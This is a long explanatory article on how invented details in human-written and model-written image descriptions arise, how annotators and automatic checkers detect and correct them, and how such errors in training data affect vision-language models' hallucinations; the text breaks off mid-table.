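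Researchers don't always remove answers they suspect a language model wrote. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 38 of them to train machine learning models. Forty-four had seen answers they believed a language model had written. Of these, 25 excluded such answers from at least some data, 12 kept them with a label, and 6 kept them without special treatment. Some of these suspicions may have been wrong, since the most common signs were an AI-like style and unusually fast work.

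### PixMo from recording to training record

Deitke and colleagues wanted long image descriptions for PixMo, but typing is slow, and annotators might have copied text from a commercial model. They therefore asked people to describe each image aloud for at least 60 seconds, later raised to 90, and kept the recordings as an "audio receipt" showing that a person had produced the description. Someone could still read a chatbot's text aloud, but this would save much less effort than pasting it. The recordings also don't show whether a description is accurate, because a person can invent a detail aloud as easily as in writing.

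At first, three people described each image, but later only one did, which Deitke and colleagues say was more efficient without lowering quality. They collected 1.3 million transcripts for 712,000 images. If every image had either one describer or three, about 290,000 had three and about 420,000 had one, so most images had no second description to compare with the first.

The describers worked from seven questions about their first impression, the objects and how many there were, any text, the positions of things, subtle details, the background, and the style and colours. None was about who the people were or why they were there, so a describer had little reason to mention a school. But the minimum time and the question about subtle details may have encouraged people to continue after they had mentioned everything they were sure of.

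A speech-recognition program then transcribed the recordings, and a text-only language model turned the transcripts into captions averaging 196 words. The model summarized the transcripts when there were three, and when there was only one, it cleaned up the text and removed "spoken artifacts". Deitke and colleagues don't list these artifacts, but if phrases like "I think" were among them, the model could have changed "I think that's a cash box" to "a cash box". Nobody has reported how often this happened.

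Later steps used the captions in several ways.

| Step | Chance to catch the cash box | Chance to multiply it |
|---|---|---|
| Three people describe the image | The other two may not mention it | All three may make the same mistake |
| One person describes the image | None | None yet |
| A text-only model rewrites the transcripts | It may drop a detail that only one person mentioned | It may remove a hedge |
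| Molmo trains on captions and transcripts | None | The box can appear in both texts for the same image |
| A text-only model writes questions and answers from the caption | None | One phrase can lead to several records |
| A person asks a question and reviews a model's answer | The person can see the photo and send the answer back | The person may accept a plausible answer |

A language model wrote the question-answer pairs in the fifth row, using only what the paper calls the "ground-truth caption". It wrote 214,000 pairs about 165,000 images, and the paper mentions no human review. The cash box and the school would both have gone uncaught, as they would in LLaVA's method.

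The 162,000 pairs in the last row were better protected because a person who could see the photo reviewed each answer. If that person asks what is beside the woman and the answer is "a cash box", the question directs their attention to the right spot. The people who counted legs and wheels in *CounterCount* did very well under similar conditions. The check is weaker when the question is about the bread and the cash box appears in the third sentence of the answer. The answers also drew on captions from a model trained on PixMo's descriptions, so the describers' common mistakes could reappear in the captions of new images.

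PixMo's developers gave the unreviewed pairs more weight than the reviewed ones in Molmo's fine-tuning mixture. Pairs written from captions alone made up 5.7% of the examples shown to the model, and pairs that people had accepted made up 3.8%. The long captions made up another 3.2%, and older academic datasets about 30%. Much of the rest taught the model to point at things, count them, or read clocks and charts.

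Deitke and colleagues tried adding COCO's short captions and other existing descriptions to the first training stage but left them out because they didn't improve caption scores. They did use questions about COCO photos during fine-tuning.

### Human-written image data in newer models

Human descriptions may not be essential for good benchmark results. When Deitke and colleagues replaced their human-based captions with GPT-4o's captions of the same images, the model still scored well. Many developers have adopted this cheap alternative. In January 2026, Clark and colleagues wrote that developers of the strongest open-weight models either relied on data from proprietary models or did not disclose their training data. Outsiders therefore can't calculate what share of current training data was written by people.

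The sources for Molmo2, PixMo's successor, are public. Its developers reused PixMo's captions, reviewed answers and unreviewed pairs, and many of the older academic datasets. The group that contains long captions and answers, for both images and video, has about 1.2 million of the 9.3 million fine-tuning examples. A language model wrote some of this group's answers from captions alone, so the share of text that people produced is smaller.

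Molmo2 also has 72,000 new question-answer pairs about sets of two to five still images. People wrote the questions and refined a language model's answers. People again spoke the video descriptions, but this time they corrected the transcripts themselves, which gave them a chance to remove mistakes. A language model then rewrote the text and merged it with machine-written captions of single frames. A description in the "human" part of the dataset can therefore include a detail, such as a cash box, that the person never mentioned.

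The instructions for questions about videos discouraged subjective questions and ones that depend on names or identities. This should have kept out many requests that invite guessing, but some remained. In one published record, the question is what message a man's gestures convey, and the answer is that he seems to be making "important points that he wants to drive home to his audience". Workers watched the videos without sound, so the person who approved this answer couldn't hear what the man was saying.

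## How are invented details found and corrected?

PixMo's reviewers could accept an answer or send it back, but a reviewer who accepts an answer because it reads well may never check whether a detail, such as a cash box, is in the photo. A more careful reviewer splits the answer into separate claims and compares each one with the photo, then marks the wrong words, names the error, and deletes, replaces or hedges them. Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, but almost always on model-written text.

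### Reviewing the bread-stall answer

In a constructed example, the answer to "What is happening in this picture?" is "A baker is selling bread she baked this morning at a farmers' market to raise money for a school, with a cash box beside her." The photo supports two of the answer's nine propositions, so the reviewer has to deal with the other seven.

Mickus and colleagues told their annotators to mark only as much text as someone would have to change or delete to make the answer correct, and to mark separate errors separately. Marking the whole sentence would be quick, but it wouldn't show what is wrong. The bread-stall answer gets seven marks under these instructions.

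| Marked words | Problem | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| baker | Guess about occupation | Replace with "woman in an apron" |
| is selling | Guess about purpose | Hedge, and mention the evidence |
| she baked | Guess about who made the bread | Delete |
| this morning | Guess about time | Delete |
| at a farmers' market | Guess about setting | Replace with "outdoors" |
| to raise money for a school | Guess about purpose | Delete |
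| with a cash box beside her | Invented object | Delete |

The corrected answer could be, "A woman in an apron is standing outdoors behind a table of bread. She may be selling it, but there are no prices or customers in the picture."

The right correction depends on what the photo shows. A mention of the apron can replace "baker", but nothing can replace the cash box because the spot beside the woman is empty. The sale is worth keeping as a guess, since the user asked what is happening and the table of loaves is some evidence for it. Nothing in the photo suggests a school, so that claim would be unsupported even as a guess.

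Errors can also depend on each other. *ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that mentions apples that aren't in the image and then describes where they are. In the bread-stall answer, the sale raises money for the school, so a reviewer who deleted the sale would have to delete the school too. Replacement text adds new claims, here that the woman is standing and wearing an apron, so the reviewer should check it against the photo as well.

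### How well do annotators agree?

Mickus and colleagues had three human annotators check each of the 20,000 answers in their dataset, SHEEP, and give each error they marked one of five labels. They released the dataset in August 2026.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Something that is not in the image | An umbrella where there is none |
| Mischaracterization | Something in the image, wrongly described | A van called a bus |
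| Misread text | Visible writing, wrongly reported | "50% OFF" given as "30% OFF" |
| Miscounting | A wrong number of visible things | Three people where there are two |
| Other | None of the above | Annotators had to explain in a comment |

The cash box is clearly an invention. "Baker" is harder to label, because it could be an invented property or a mischaracterization of a woman who is in the photograph. Annotators often chose invention when the expected label was mischaracterization, or the reverse.

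SHEEP counts a claim as an error if it can't be verified from the image. Hedging isn't an error, but the hedged claim still needs visible support. "She may be selling it" would therefore pass only if the annotator thought a table of loaves was evidence of a sale.

The answers are split equally among Chinese, English, French and Italian. In each language, 2,300 are a random sample of answers from five models, and another 2,300 are model answers that Gemma 3, a vision-language model, selected to better balance the types of error. The remaining 400 are human-written, but people wrote only 100 of them directly in that language. The other 300 are machine translations that the researchers checked and corrected by hand.

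The table shows how far annotators agreed. As with kappa, 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Question | Random model answers | Selected model answers | Human-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer contain an error? | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| What type is it, if all annotators saw one? | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

For the yes-or-no question, 0.57 means that two annotators gave the same verdict on about 79% of the answers, and 0.41 means about 71%. Agreement also varied by language, with values of 0.32 in French and 0.50 in Chinese for model answers.

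Annotators agreed less about which words to mark. For the selected model answers, the average overlap between two annotators' marks was 0.42, where 1 means they marked exactly the same text. In one French example, a model wrote that a black sheep was grazing with its head down. All three annotators called this an invention, but one marked four separate stretches of text, one marked two, and one marked the whole answer. Editing the answer from each annotator's marks would give three different results.

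### Errors that people planted

SHEEP can't show that people's mistakes are easier to find than models' mistakes, even though agreement was higher on human-written answers, because its writers made their mistakes on purpose. They belonged to the research team and knew how the annotation worked. Each answer was supposed to contain one type of error and otherwise be coherent, and the annotator had to be able to find the error from the image alone. The writing interface tracked the error types so that writers could keep them balanced.

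Ordinary slips don't follow such rules. One answer may contain several, and some may be impossible to check. The writer also believes what they wrote, and a reader with the same expectations may believe it too.

Mickus and colleagues also told writers to imitate language models, for example by sometimes opening with a compliment on the question. This suited their aim of testing whether human-written errors could replace model errors in a benchmark for automatic checkers, but it makes SHEEP a poor sample of how people normally answer.

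Every human-written answer in SHEEP was supposed to contain an error, but pairs of annotators checking the answers disagreed on more than a fifth of them, with one marking an error and the other marking nothing. So on average, annotators left at least a tenth of the planted errors unmarked, and possibly more, since both could miss the same one. Some may have seen the supposed error and decided it wasn't one. Still, the annotators were trained and knew they were looking for hallucinations, so a reviewer of ordinary training data could easily miss more.

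Mickus and colleagues also tested automatic checkers on both kinds of text. Gemma 3 gave each answer one label, which they counted as correct if at least one annotator had used it. HalluShift++ checks individual tokens, using signals from inside a model as it processes the answer.

| Checker and measure | Human-written answers | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3: correct labels | 66% | 46% to 57%, depending on the model |
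| HalluShift++: wrong tokens that it flagged | 85% | 67% (random), 70% (selected) |
| HalluShift++: flagged tokens that were wrong | 26% | 18% (random), 27% (selected) |

HalluShift++ found most of the planted errors, but about three quarters of the tokens it flagged were correct, so a reviewer who relied on it would spend most of their time checking text with no errors.

The researchers also had ten models act as checkers and compared their scores on human-written and model answers. The correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.92, depending on which model had written the answers. This is good evidence that planted errors can help rank automatic checkers, but it doesn't show that a high-ranking checker would find an honest mistake.

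### Should a plausible guess be an error?

SHEEP treats an unsupported guess as an error, but *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023) gives interpretation its own label, "analysis". The paper's dataset, M-HalDetect, contains 16,000 descriptions of 4,000 COCO photos, all written by InstructBLIP, an early vision-language model. Ten annotators, who had to reach 85% accuracy in a training course, labelled parts of each description as accurate, inaccurate, analysis or, as a last resort, unsure.

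The "analysis" category covers subjective interpretations with no direct visual basis, but implausible ones count as inaccurate. "Is selling" would probably be analysis. The school might be too, if the annotator found it plausible enough, although SHEEP's rules would make it an error. Unmarked words counted as accurate by default, so any invented detail that an annotator overlooked entered the data as accurate.

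Gunjal and colleagues trained a classifier on these labels. It labelled about 79% of sentences correctly when it only had to separate inaccurate ones from the rest, and about 71% when analysis was a third class. They preferred the three-class version because the two-class version tended to give analysis very high scores, so choosing answers by those scores would have favoured interpretation over description.

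The researchers then had InstructBLIP write 64 descriptions of each image and kept the one the classifier scored best. In a test on 50 images, people judged 87% of the descriptive content in the chosen descriptions to be true, up from 71% for InstructBLIP's usual descriptions. These percentages exclude analysis, so a description could add several plausible guesses about a school without lowering its score.

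Training InstructBLIP to avoid analysis didn't make its descriptions more accurate. When Gunjal and colleagues tried this, 70% of the descriptive content was true, about the same as before training. The figure rose to 83% when they ignored analysis and discouraged only inaccurate text. They suspect this is because InstructBLIP often ends with a sentence of analysis. A model that learns to avoid that sentence may keep generating text after it has run out of accurate details.

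### Rewriting the wrong words

Correcting an error, rather than only marking it, also shows a model what to write instead. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked people to rewrite the hallucinated parts of a model's answers to about 1,400 prompts. The model was called Muffin. The corrected answers average 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

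People often find it hard to rank two long answers, because each may be right where the other is wrong. If both give the wrong time for a clock in the photograph, ranking them also doesn't provide the right time. When an annotator corrects an answer instead, the two versions differ only where the annotator changed something, so a model can't learn to prefer one for an unrelated reason, such as its style.

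Training makes the corrected version more probable relative to the original, with extra weight on the changed words. Yu and colleagues counted each changed word five times. If an annotator changes 4 words in a 64-word answer, those words would normally make up about 6% of the score. With the extra weight, they make up 25% (20 parts out of 80).

People then checked answers to 146 test prompts for hallucinations of any type.

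| Version of Muffin | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 109 (74.7%) |
| After fine-tuning on short answers from VQA v2.0 only | 95 (65.1%) |
| After the full method, including the corrections | 81 (55.5%) |

About half of the improvement therefore came from fine-tuning on existing short, human-written answers. The paper's headline figure, a 34.8% reduction, covers only hallucinated objects. The reduction across all types of hallucination was about 26%, and more than half of the answers still contained an error.

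However, the model trained on 200 corrections hallucinated about as often as one trained on 2,200 of the rankings that Sun and colleagues had collected. The people were correcting a model's answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would correct answers written by other people.

Yu and colleagues also warn that a correct answer can become wrong after the review. Developers often crop images at random during training to add variety, and this can remove something the answer mentions. If the crop removes the table, "a table of bread" becomes an invented detail. With random cropping, 59.6% of the model's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 55.5% without it. The difference is only six answers and could be chance, but the problem is real and easy to avoid.

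### Keeping the reason for a correction

The corrected bread-stall answer doesn't show why the cash box was removed from the description. A fuller record would keep the image, the request, the original answer, a critique and the revised answer. The critique could read, "The ground beside her is visible, and there is no cash box. The photo doesn't show what the money is for."

*Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of about 200,000 examples, with preferences and written feedback on text, images, audio and video. Ji and colleagues use the feedback to train models because a choice between two answers shows little about why it was made.

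Keeping the original answer could also help developers fix errors copied into their datasets. They could search for the faulty sentence and replace it, and use the critique to check for the same details in any question-answer pairs based on the answer.

### Automatic editing

Wada and colleagues built ZINA to find and correct errors in descriptions without human help. One model lists the wrong words and classifies each one. An ordinary program then tags those words, and a second model either replaces them or leaves them as they are. Because the program copies the rest of the text, the models can't change it by accident. When the researchers gave the whole task to GPT-4o, it also made unnecessary changes, such as shortening "ticket vending machine" to "ticket machine".

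ZINA was trained and tested on VisionHall, a dataset built for the purpose. It has 6,854 descriptions by twelve models, in which 211 crowd workers marked the errors, and 20,000 more with errors that a language model inserted. On 400 test descriptions, ZINA scored 45.2 for finding the wrong words and naming their type, compared with 29.4 for GPT-4o. This score, called F1, goes up to 100 and penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. ZINA is much better at detecting that something is wrong than at identifying the exact words. On another dataset, where it only had to detect whether a segment of text contained a hallucination, it was right 88% of the time.

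In these tests, the models also received a human-written image description that Wada and colleagues treat as reliable. GPT-4o scored 27.0 with the description alone, only slightly less than with both the description and the image. It seems to have found most errors by comparing the description with the text it was checking.

Relying on reference descriptions is a serious limitation for checking human-written answers, because the references can also contain invented details. The reference descriptions come from DCI, which Garg and colleagues' raters often judged worse on hallucinations than ImageInWords. If the bread-stall sentence were the reference, a checker might "correct" an accurate answer by adding the invented cash box. Most human-written training answers also have no separate reference to check against.

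ZINA also limits how text can be corrected. The instructions in the supplement to *ZINA* tell the second model to return either a corrected word or the original one. They don't mention deleting or hedging, which were the right corrections for five of the seven marks in the bread-stall answer. None of the six error types (objects, attributes, numbers, visible text, relations and named entities) clearly covers a guess about why someone is selling bread.

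Park, Kim and Kim (2025) argue in *HalLoc* that a simple verdict doesn't fit text that is neither clearly true nor clearly hallucinated, and they built a dataset of 150,000 examples for training checkers that give a degree of confidence. The examples include answers to instructions and have labels for individual tokens. A reviewer could use such a checker to delete the cash box at once and look at "baker" more carefully. Wada and colleagues note that HalLoc's errors were inserted artificially, so they have the same weakness as SHEEP's planted errors.

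### Can stronger models do the checking?

Stronger models are better at detecting invented details, but their performance depends heavily on who wrote the text. For *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2025) had people judge about 104,000 sentences from image captions, then had models score how well each sentence matched its image. The table gives the percentage chance that a model scored a correct sentence above an incorrect one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

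| Checker | Captions by ShareGPT | Captions by GPT-5 | Captions by Gemini 3 Pro | Average for eight caption writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2 | 75.8 | 54.2 | 79.8 |
| GPT-5 | 85.4 | 69.8 | 60.4 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 (400B) | 81.1 | 65.1 | 53.0 | 72.1 |

Errors by ShareGPT, an older model, were fairly easy to detect. Gemini 3 Pro performed close to chance when detecting errors in its own captions, and the other two models did only slightly better or worse on those captions. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may be better at detecting errors but may also make subtler ones.

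All the captions came from models, so the scores don't show how well a checker would do on human answers. Checkers tend to favour captions they generated themselves, which shouldn't be a problem with human-written text. They also tend to accept sentences from the beginning of an answer and are weak at counting, and both of these weaknesses could matter for human text.

The test is also limited because Saito and colleagues left out sentences that people couldn't judge, for instance because they mentioned a smell. This is reasonable for a test that needs right answers, but it probably excludes many guesses about purpose or time. The test is therefore a better measure of whether a model would catch the cash box than of whether it would question the school.

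The table compares how the main projects treated errors and guesses.

| Work | Who wrote the text | Treatment of a clear error | Treatment of a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mickus and colleagues | Five models, and people who planted errors | People mark and label it | An error unless the image supports it |
| Gunjal and colleagues | InstructBLIP | People mark it | "Analysis" if plausible |
| Yu and colleagues | Muffin | People rewrite it | No separate label |
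| Wada and colleagues | Twelve models | People mark it, and ZINA replaces it | No separate label |
| Saito and colleagues | Ten models | People mark the sentence | Left out if people can't judge it |

Only SHEEP contains human-written answers, and none of these projects tested a checker on mistakes that people had made by accident.

### Costs and misses

Second readers are expensive mainly because they need time to look. SHEEP's annotators earned about €15 an hour and checked about 1,250 answers each over a month. If a short answer takes two minutes to check, each reading costs 50 cents at that wage, and having three people read each of 10,000 answers costs €15,000. Each comparison of two long descriptions in Garg and colleagues' study took 15 to 20 minutes, which would cost about €4 to €5 at the same wage.

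Automatic checkers should cost much less per answer than human ones, though none of these papers gives a price to compare directly. Gunjal and colleagues say that their classifier is much cheaper than human evaluation but can't robustly replace it. Some methods need a lot of computing, such as one that writes 64 descriptions and keeps only one. Wada and colleagues warn that ZINA's two stages make it slow and that it often misses errors.

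Human and automatic review probably miss different things. A tired person may overlook a wrong number in the middle of a paragraph, which a program would at least process. A second reader may share the first writer's assumption that the woman in the photograph is a baker, and a model that has learned from many such answers may accept it too, so adding an automatic checker wouldn't necessarily catch the mistake.

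Letting a model choose which answers people check can save money, but it can also miss many errors. In SHEEP, Gemma 3 selected answers for annotation. It flagged many answers in which annotators found nothing wrong, which wastes time. In the random sample, it also passed many answers in which annotators did find errors, and nobody would have read those if people had checked only the flagged answers.

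## What does a model learn from answers with invented details?

Supervised fine-tuning treats an invented detail as correct if reviewers miss it. In theory, this teaches a model to mention things it can't see. Experiments with machine-written answers support this: models invented less after researchers removed false details from their training data. But answer length, true details that a small model can't make out, and leading questions also affect how much a model invents. No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of human mistakes.

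### How training rewards the cash box

Fine-tuning adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. For one training answer, the loss is the negative sum of the log-probabilities of its words:

loss = −[log p(word 1 | image, request) + log p(word 2 | image, request, word 1) + … + log p(word n | image, request, words 1 to n−1)]

Each p is the probability the model gives the answer's next word, based on the image, the request and the answer's earlier words. A word adds nothing to the loss if its probability is 1, and adds more the lower its probability is.

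Suppose that during training on the bread-stall answer, the model gives "bread" a probability of 60% and "cash box" a probability of 2%. The table treats "cash box" as a single word and uses natural logarithms.

| Word in the answer | Probability | Added to the loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| bread | 60% | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| cash box | 2% | 3.91 | 0.98 |

The loss formula doesn't account for whether the photo shows the object. The model lowers its loss by making "cash box" more probable, just as it does with "bread". The push on a word's score is 1 minus the word's probability, so training pushes harder on "cash box" because the model gave it a lower probability.

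To make "bread" more probable, the model can learn to recognize loaves. The photo shows no cash box, so to make "cash box" more probable, the model has to guess from the rest of the scene and the answer's earlier words about selling and raising money. It could also memorize the photo, especially if developers train on each record several times, but that would not lower its loss on other photos.

The formula also shows how often the model would guess. Suppose 100 similar photos show bread stalls without a cash box, and 20 of the answers mention one anyway. If the model can't tell which photos have the false answers, its average loss is lowest when it gives the cash box a probability of 20%. If it then picks its words at random according to their probabilities, it will mention a cash box in about 20% of its answers about such stalls.

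Developers can instead make the model always choose the most probable wording, which would remove the cash box. But if 60 of the 100 writers had called the woman a baker, the model would call every such woman a baker. Majority voting has the same problem, because it keeps the guesses that most people share.

The formula shows what training favours, but it doesn't show how much a real model learns, because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum and the model has already learned from a great deal of other text and images.

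Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Generate, but Verify*, changed the loss so that training on known errors didn't make them more probable. They used rules and GPT-4o-mini to make false versions of existing LLaVA training answers, marked the false phrases, and gave the words in them zero weight in the loss. The model learned to put a warning marker after false phrases. In LLaVA-1.5, this training alone lowered a score for hallucinated objects from 7.8 to 7.2. The share of descriptions with a hallucination barely changed, from 36.4% to 36.3%.

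That is a small gain, but the researchers had added the false phrases themselves. They assumed that the original LLaVA answers were accurate, so any invented detail already in those answers, such as a cash box, kept its full weight in training.

### Removing errors from machine-written answers

That assumption looks doubtful. Yu, Li and colleagues (2023) estimated in *HalluciDoctor* how many sentences contained errors in two sets of machine-written training answers: LLaVA's 158,000 examples and about 3,500 made for the model MiniGPT-4. They then removed suspected errors automatically and repeated the estimate.

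| Training data | Absent object | Wrong relation | Wrong attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, original | 28.1% | 36.0% | 33.7% |
| LLaVA, cleaned | 8.3% | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| MiniGPT-4, original | 22.6% | 35.6% | 31.6% |
| MiniGPT-4, cleaned | 13.3% | 21.7% | 23.8% |

These figures are rough because programs, not people, decided what each image showed.

The cleaning method cross-checks each answer against several models. A parser splits the answer into objects, attributes and relations, and ChatGPT writes a question about each one, such as "What is beside the woman?" Three vision-language models answer the question from the image. Another program scores each reply from 0 to 1 for how well it agrees with the original answer. If the replies were "nothing", "a table" and "a box", they might score 0, 0.1 and 0.8. The average would be 0.3, below the cutoff of 0.5, so ChatGPT would rewrite the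 passage without the cash box.

This works only if the models don't make the same guess as the person who wrote the answer. If all three models label the woman a baker, "baker" stays.

Yu, Li and colleagues then trained MiniGPT-4 and another model, mPLUG-Owl, on the original and cleaned LLaVA data. They also tried an extended version that added pictures with objects inserted into scenes where they rarely appear. The added pictures were meant to weaken the models' learned association between things that usually appear together. The table gives the share of sentences with each kind of error in the models' descriptions of 500 new photos.

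| Model | Training data | Absent object | Wrong relation | Wrong attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | Original | 35.0% | 34.8% | 26.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Cleaned | 19.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Cleaned and extended | 16.6% | 17.1% | 20.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl | Original | 32.6% | 32.0% | 29.1% |
| mPLUG-Owl | Cleaned | 22.2% | 21.1% | 24.2% |
| mPLUG-Owl | Cleaned and extended | 19.3% | 17.6% | 16.5% |

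The researchers changed the data and kept the other training settings the same, so this is good evidence that false details in training answers lead models to invent more of them.

A higher cutoff removes more text. Raising the cutoff as far as 0.5 reduced hallucinations, with MiniGPT-4's average hallucination score falling from 21.7 without cleaning to 13.8. Raising it to 0.9 removed many true details too. The hallucination score stayed about the same (13.6), but the score on a general test of abilities dropped from 1,207 to 739. Hallucinations didn't keep falling as more text was removed, which suggests that the benefit came from removing false details and not just from shortening the answers.

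The scoring has a weakness, though, because BLIP-2, one of the models that helped clean the training data, also helped label the 500 test photos. A model trained on text consistent with BLIP-2's outputs may score better on BLIP-2's labels even where those labels are wrong. In a manual check of 200 examples, the cleaned answers scored higher for accuracy than the originals, by 451 points to 371. This supports the claim that cleaning made the data more accurate, but the check didn't test the trained models.

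The false details in LLaVA's data came from GPT-4 or from the human-written captions it was given. The experiment doesn't separate these two sources, so it can't show how much of the harm came from the human captions.

### True details that a model can't see

A true detail can have the same effect as an invented one. If the photo does contain a cash box too small for the model to make out, the model still has to guess to predict the words.

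Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Visual Gap*, tested a way to remove such details from training captions. Their method, KnowAda, first has Gemini write questions about a caption. The model that is going to learn from the caption answers each question ten times while looking at the image, and Gemini marks the answers. The difficulty of a question is the share of wrong answers:

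difficulty = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + right answers)

A question counts as unknown if its difficulty is above a chosen threshold. In the paper's example, a photo shows a monorail in Las Vegas with three limousines parked under the track. The model gets the number of limousines wrong 6 times out of 10, so that question's difficulty is 0.6. It gets the type of vehicle on the track wrong 4 times out of 10, for a difficulty of 0.4. At a threshold of 0.5, only the limousine question is unknown. The paper says that both become unknown at a threshold of 0.7, but by its own definition both would be known, because their difficulties are below 0.7.

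Gemini then rewrites the caption to remove the unknown details or make them vaguer. In this example, "three limousines" becomes "vehicles" and the Sahara hotel becomes "a hotel".

In the main experiments the threshold was 0.2, so three wrong answers out of ten were enough to remove a detail. This shortened DOCCI's human-written captions from an average of 122 words to an average of 81 to 84. The researchers trained three small models on the original and adapted captions. People then judged the models' descriptions of new photos.

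| Model | Training captions | Claims that the photo contradicts | Details covered | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | Original | 33.4% | 48.1% | 109 |
| LLaVA-7B | Adapted | 17.1% | 31.8% | 55 |
| TinyLLaVA | Original | 51.8% | 31.4% | 100 |
| TinyLLaVA | Adapted | 34.5% | 22.5% | 53 |
| PaliGemma | Original | 20.4% | 43.2% | 62 |
| PaliGemma | Adapted | 18.3% | 38.9% | 65 |

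LLaVA-7B's error rate fell by about half, but its descriptions also covered a third fewer of the details in the human captions. These figures come from only 20 images per model, or about 175 claims each. One bad description can contain many false claims, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with 175 independent claims. An automatic check on 4,000 images also showed an improvement for LLaVA-7B, from 47.2% to 33.7%.

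KnowAda would also remove some details that people invented, even though it treats the caption as correct. If a caption mentions a cash box that isn't there and the model keeps answering that there is nothing beside the woman, Gemini marks those answers wrong and KnowAda removes the box from the caption. But if the caption writer guessed that she is a baker and the model also says "baker" nine times out of ten, KnowAda counts the question as known and keeps the guess. Like HalluciDoctor, KnowAda is least likely to remove the guesses that people and models share.

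### Is it the details or the length?

Most of KnowAda's gain seems to come from teaching the model to write less, rather than from which details it removes. For comparison, Yanuka and colleagues removed random details instead of the ones LLaVA-7B couldn't identify. By the automatic measure, the share of contradicted claims was 47.2% with the original captions, 34.7% with random removal and 33.7% with KnowAda. The researchers conclude that details the model can't identify are a problem, but random removal achieved 12.5 of the 13.5 percentage points by which KnowAda reduced contradicted claims.

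PaliGemma's results fit this explanation. Training it on the adapted human captions didn't shorten its descriptions and lowered its error rate by only about two points.

Writing less probably helps because models make more mistakes later in a description. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) reports that in 1,500 captions written by LLaVA-1.5, 4.12% of the objects mentioned in a caption's first claim were hallucinated, compared with 17.92% from the fourth claim on. A model that stops after two or three claims avoids the least reliable part.

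Length doesn't fully explain hallucination, however. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares models that fill in an answer's words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Of these, the model with the shortest captions, averaging 63.5 words, had the highest share of hallucinations. Another, Dimple, hallucinated much more than LLaVA-Next, a conventional model with the same training data, so the way a model learns and writes matters as well as the data.

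The KnowAda experiments also show why a model's error rate is a poor measure of errors in its training data. When LLaVA-7B was trained on human captions, 33.4% of its claims were contradicted, compared with 19.3% when it was trained on Gemini's descriptions of the same photos. Yanuka and colleagues consider the human captions more reliable, but they were longer and contained slightly more details that the small models couldn't see. The higher error rate therefore doesn't mean that people invented more than Gemini.

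### Learning facts the model doesn't know

The idea behind KnowAda comes partly from research on text. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*) fine-tuned the language model PaLM 2-S on factual questions with short answers. Before training, they had the model answer each question 170 times and counted a fact as unknown if it never gave the right answer. They varied the share of unknown facts in the training data but kept the number of examples the same.

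The model learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training early, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes, the model had learned them all but had become worse at questions it could answer before. With half the training facts unknown, its accuracy on test questions was 43.0% at the early stop and 38.8% after 50 passes. When all the training facts were unknown, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8% on the facts it had known best.

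Gekhman and colleagues think the model was learning to give answers that its knowledge didn't support, and the loss formula suggests something similar about the cash box. The harm even spread to kinds of questions that weren't in the training data. But all the unknown facts were true, so they are more like a real cash box that the model can't see than an invented one.

The researchers also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered only 56% to 59% of the test questions, but it got 61.8% of those right, and this figure no longer fell with more training. For the bread stall, the equivalent would be answering that the photo doesn't show what the money is for. The result suggests that such answers are useful training examples, though the experiment involved no images.

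In a follow-up, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues cast doubt on the idea that models learn a habit of guessing. They found the same effect in three other language models. Accuracy on facts the models already knew fell by about 15 percentage points as they learned new ones. The decline began after only one or two passes, so a short training run isn't necessarily safe.

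To find out why learning new facts can make a model forget old ones, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model made-up facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model knew nothing about either kind, so if it were just learning to guess, both should have done similar harm. After a million new facts, the realistic names had reduced its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes had reduced it by no more than 4. The researchers conclude that new facts mainly interfere with similar facts the model already stores. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece can make it forget that Milan is in Italy.

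This is a serious challenge to the guessing explanation, but it doesn't rule out guessing about photos. The researchers counted only wrong answers to questions that the model used to get right. A model that invents a cash box when describing a new photo hasn't forgotten anything, so their measure would miss that error. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also describes earlier work in which models answered unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers they had learned for unfamiliar training examples. That looks much more like a habit of guessing, and both effects could be real.

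If interference works the same way with images, an invented cash box in an answer about one bread stall should mostly affect the model's descriptions of similar stalls and have little effect on its descriptions of kitchens. None of these experiments tested this.

### Expectations and leading questions

In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) blame other causes. Their test, HalluScope, uses two sets of 3,000 photos and four questions about each photo. In one example, a baseball player has a bat but no cap. The first three questions check, in turn, for a bat, a statue and a cap. The fourth is "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?", which presupposes a cap. A model passes the fourth only if it rejects that assumption.

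The table gives the share of correct responses for the set that used COCO's object labels.

| Model | Object present | Unrelated object, absent | Expected object, absent | Question presupposes the absent object |
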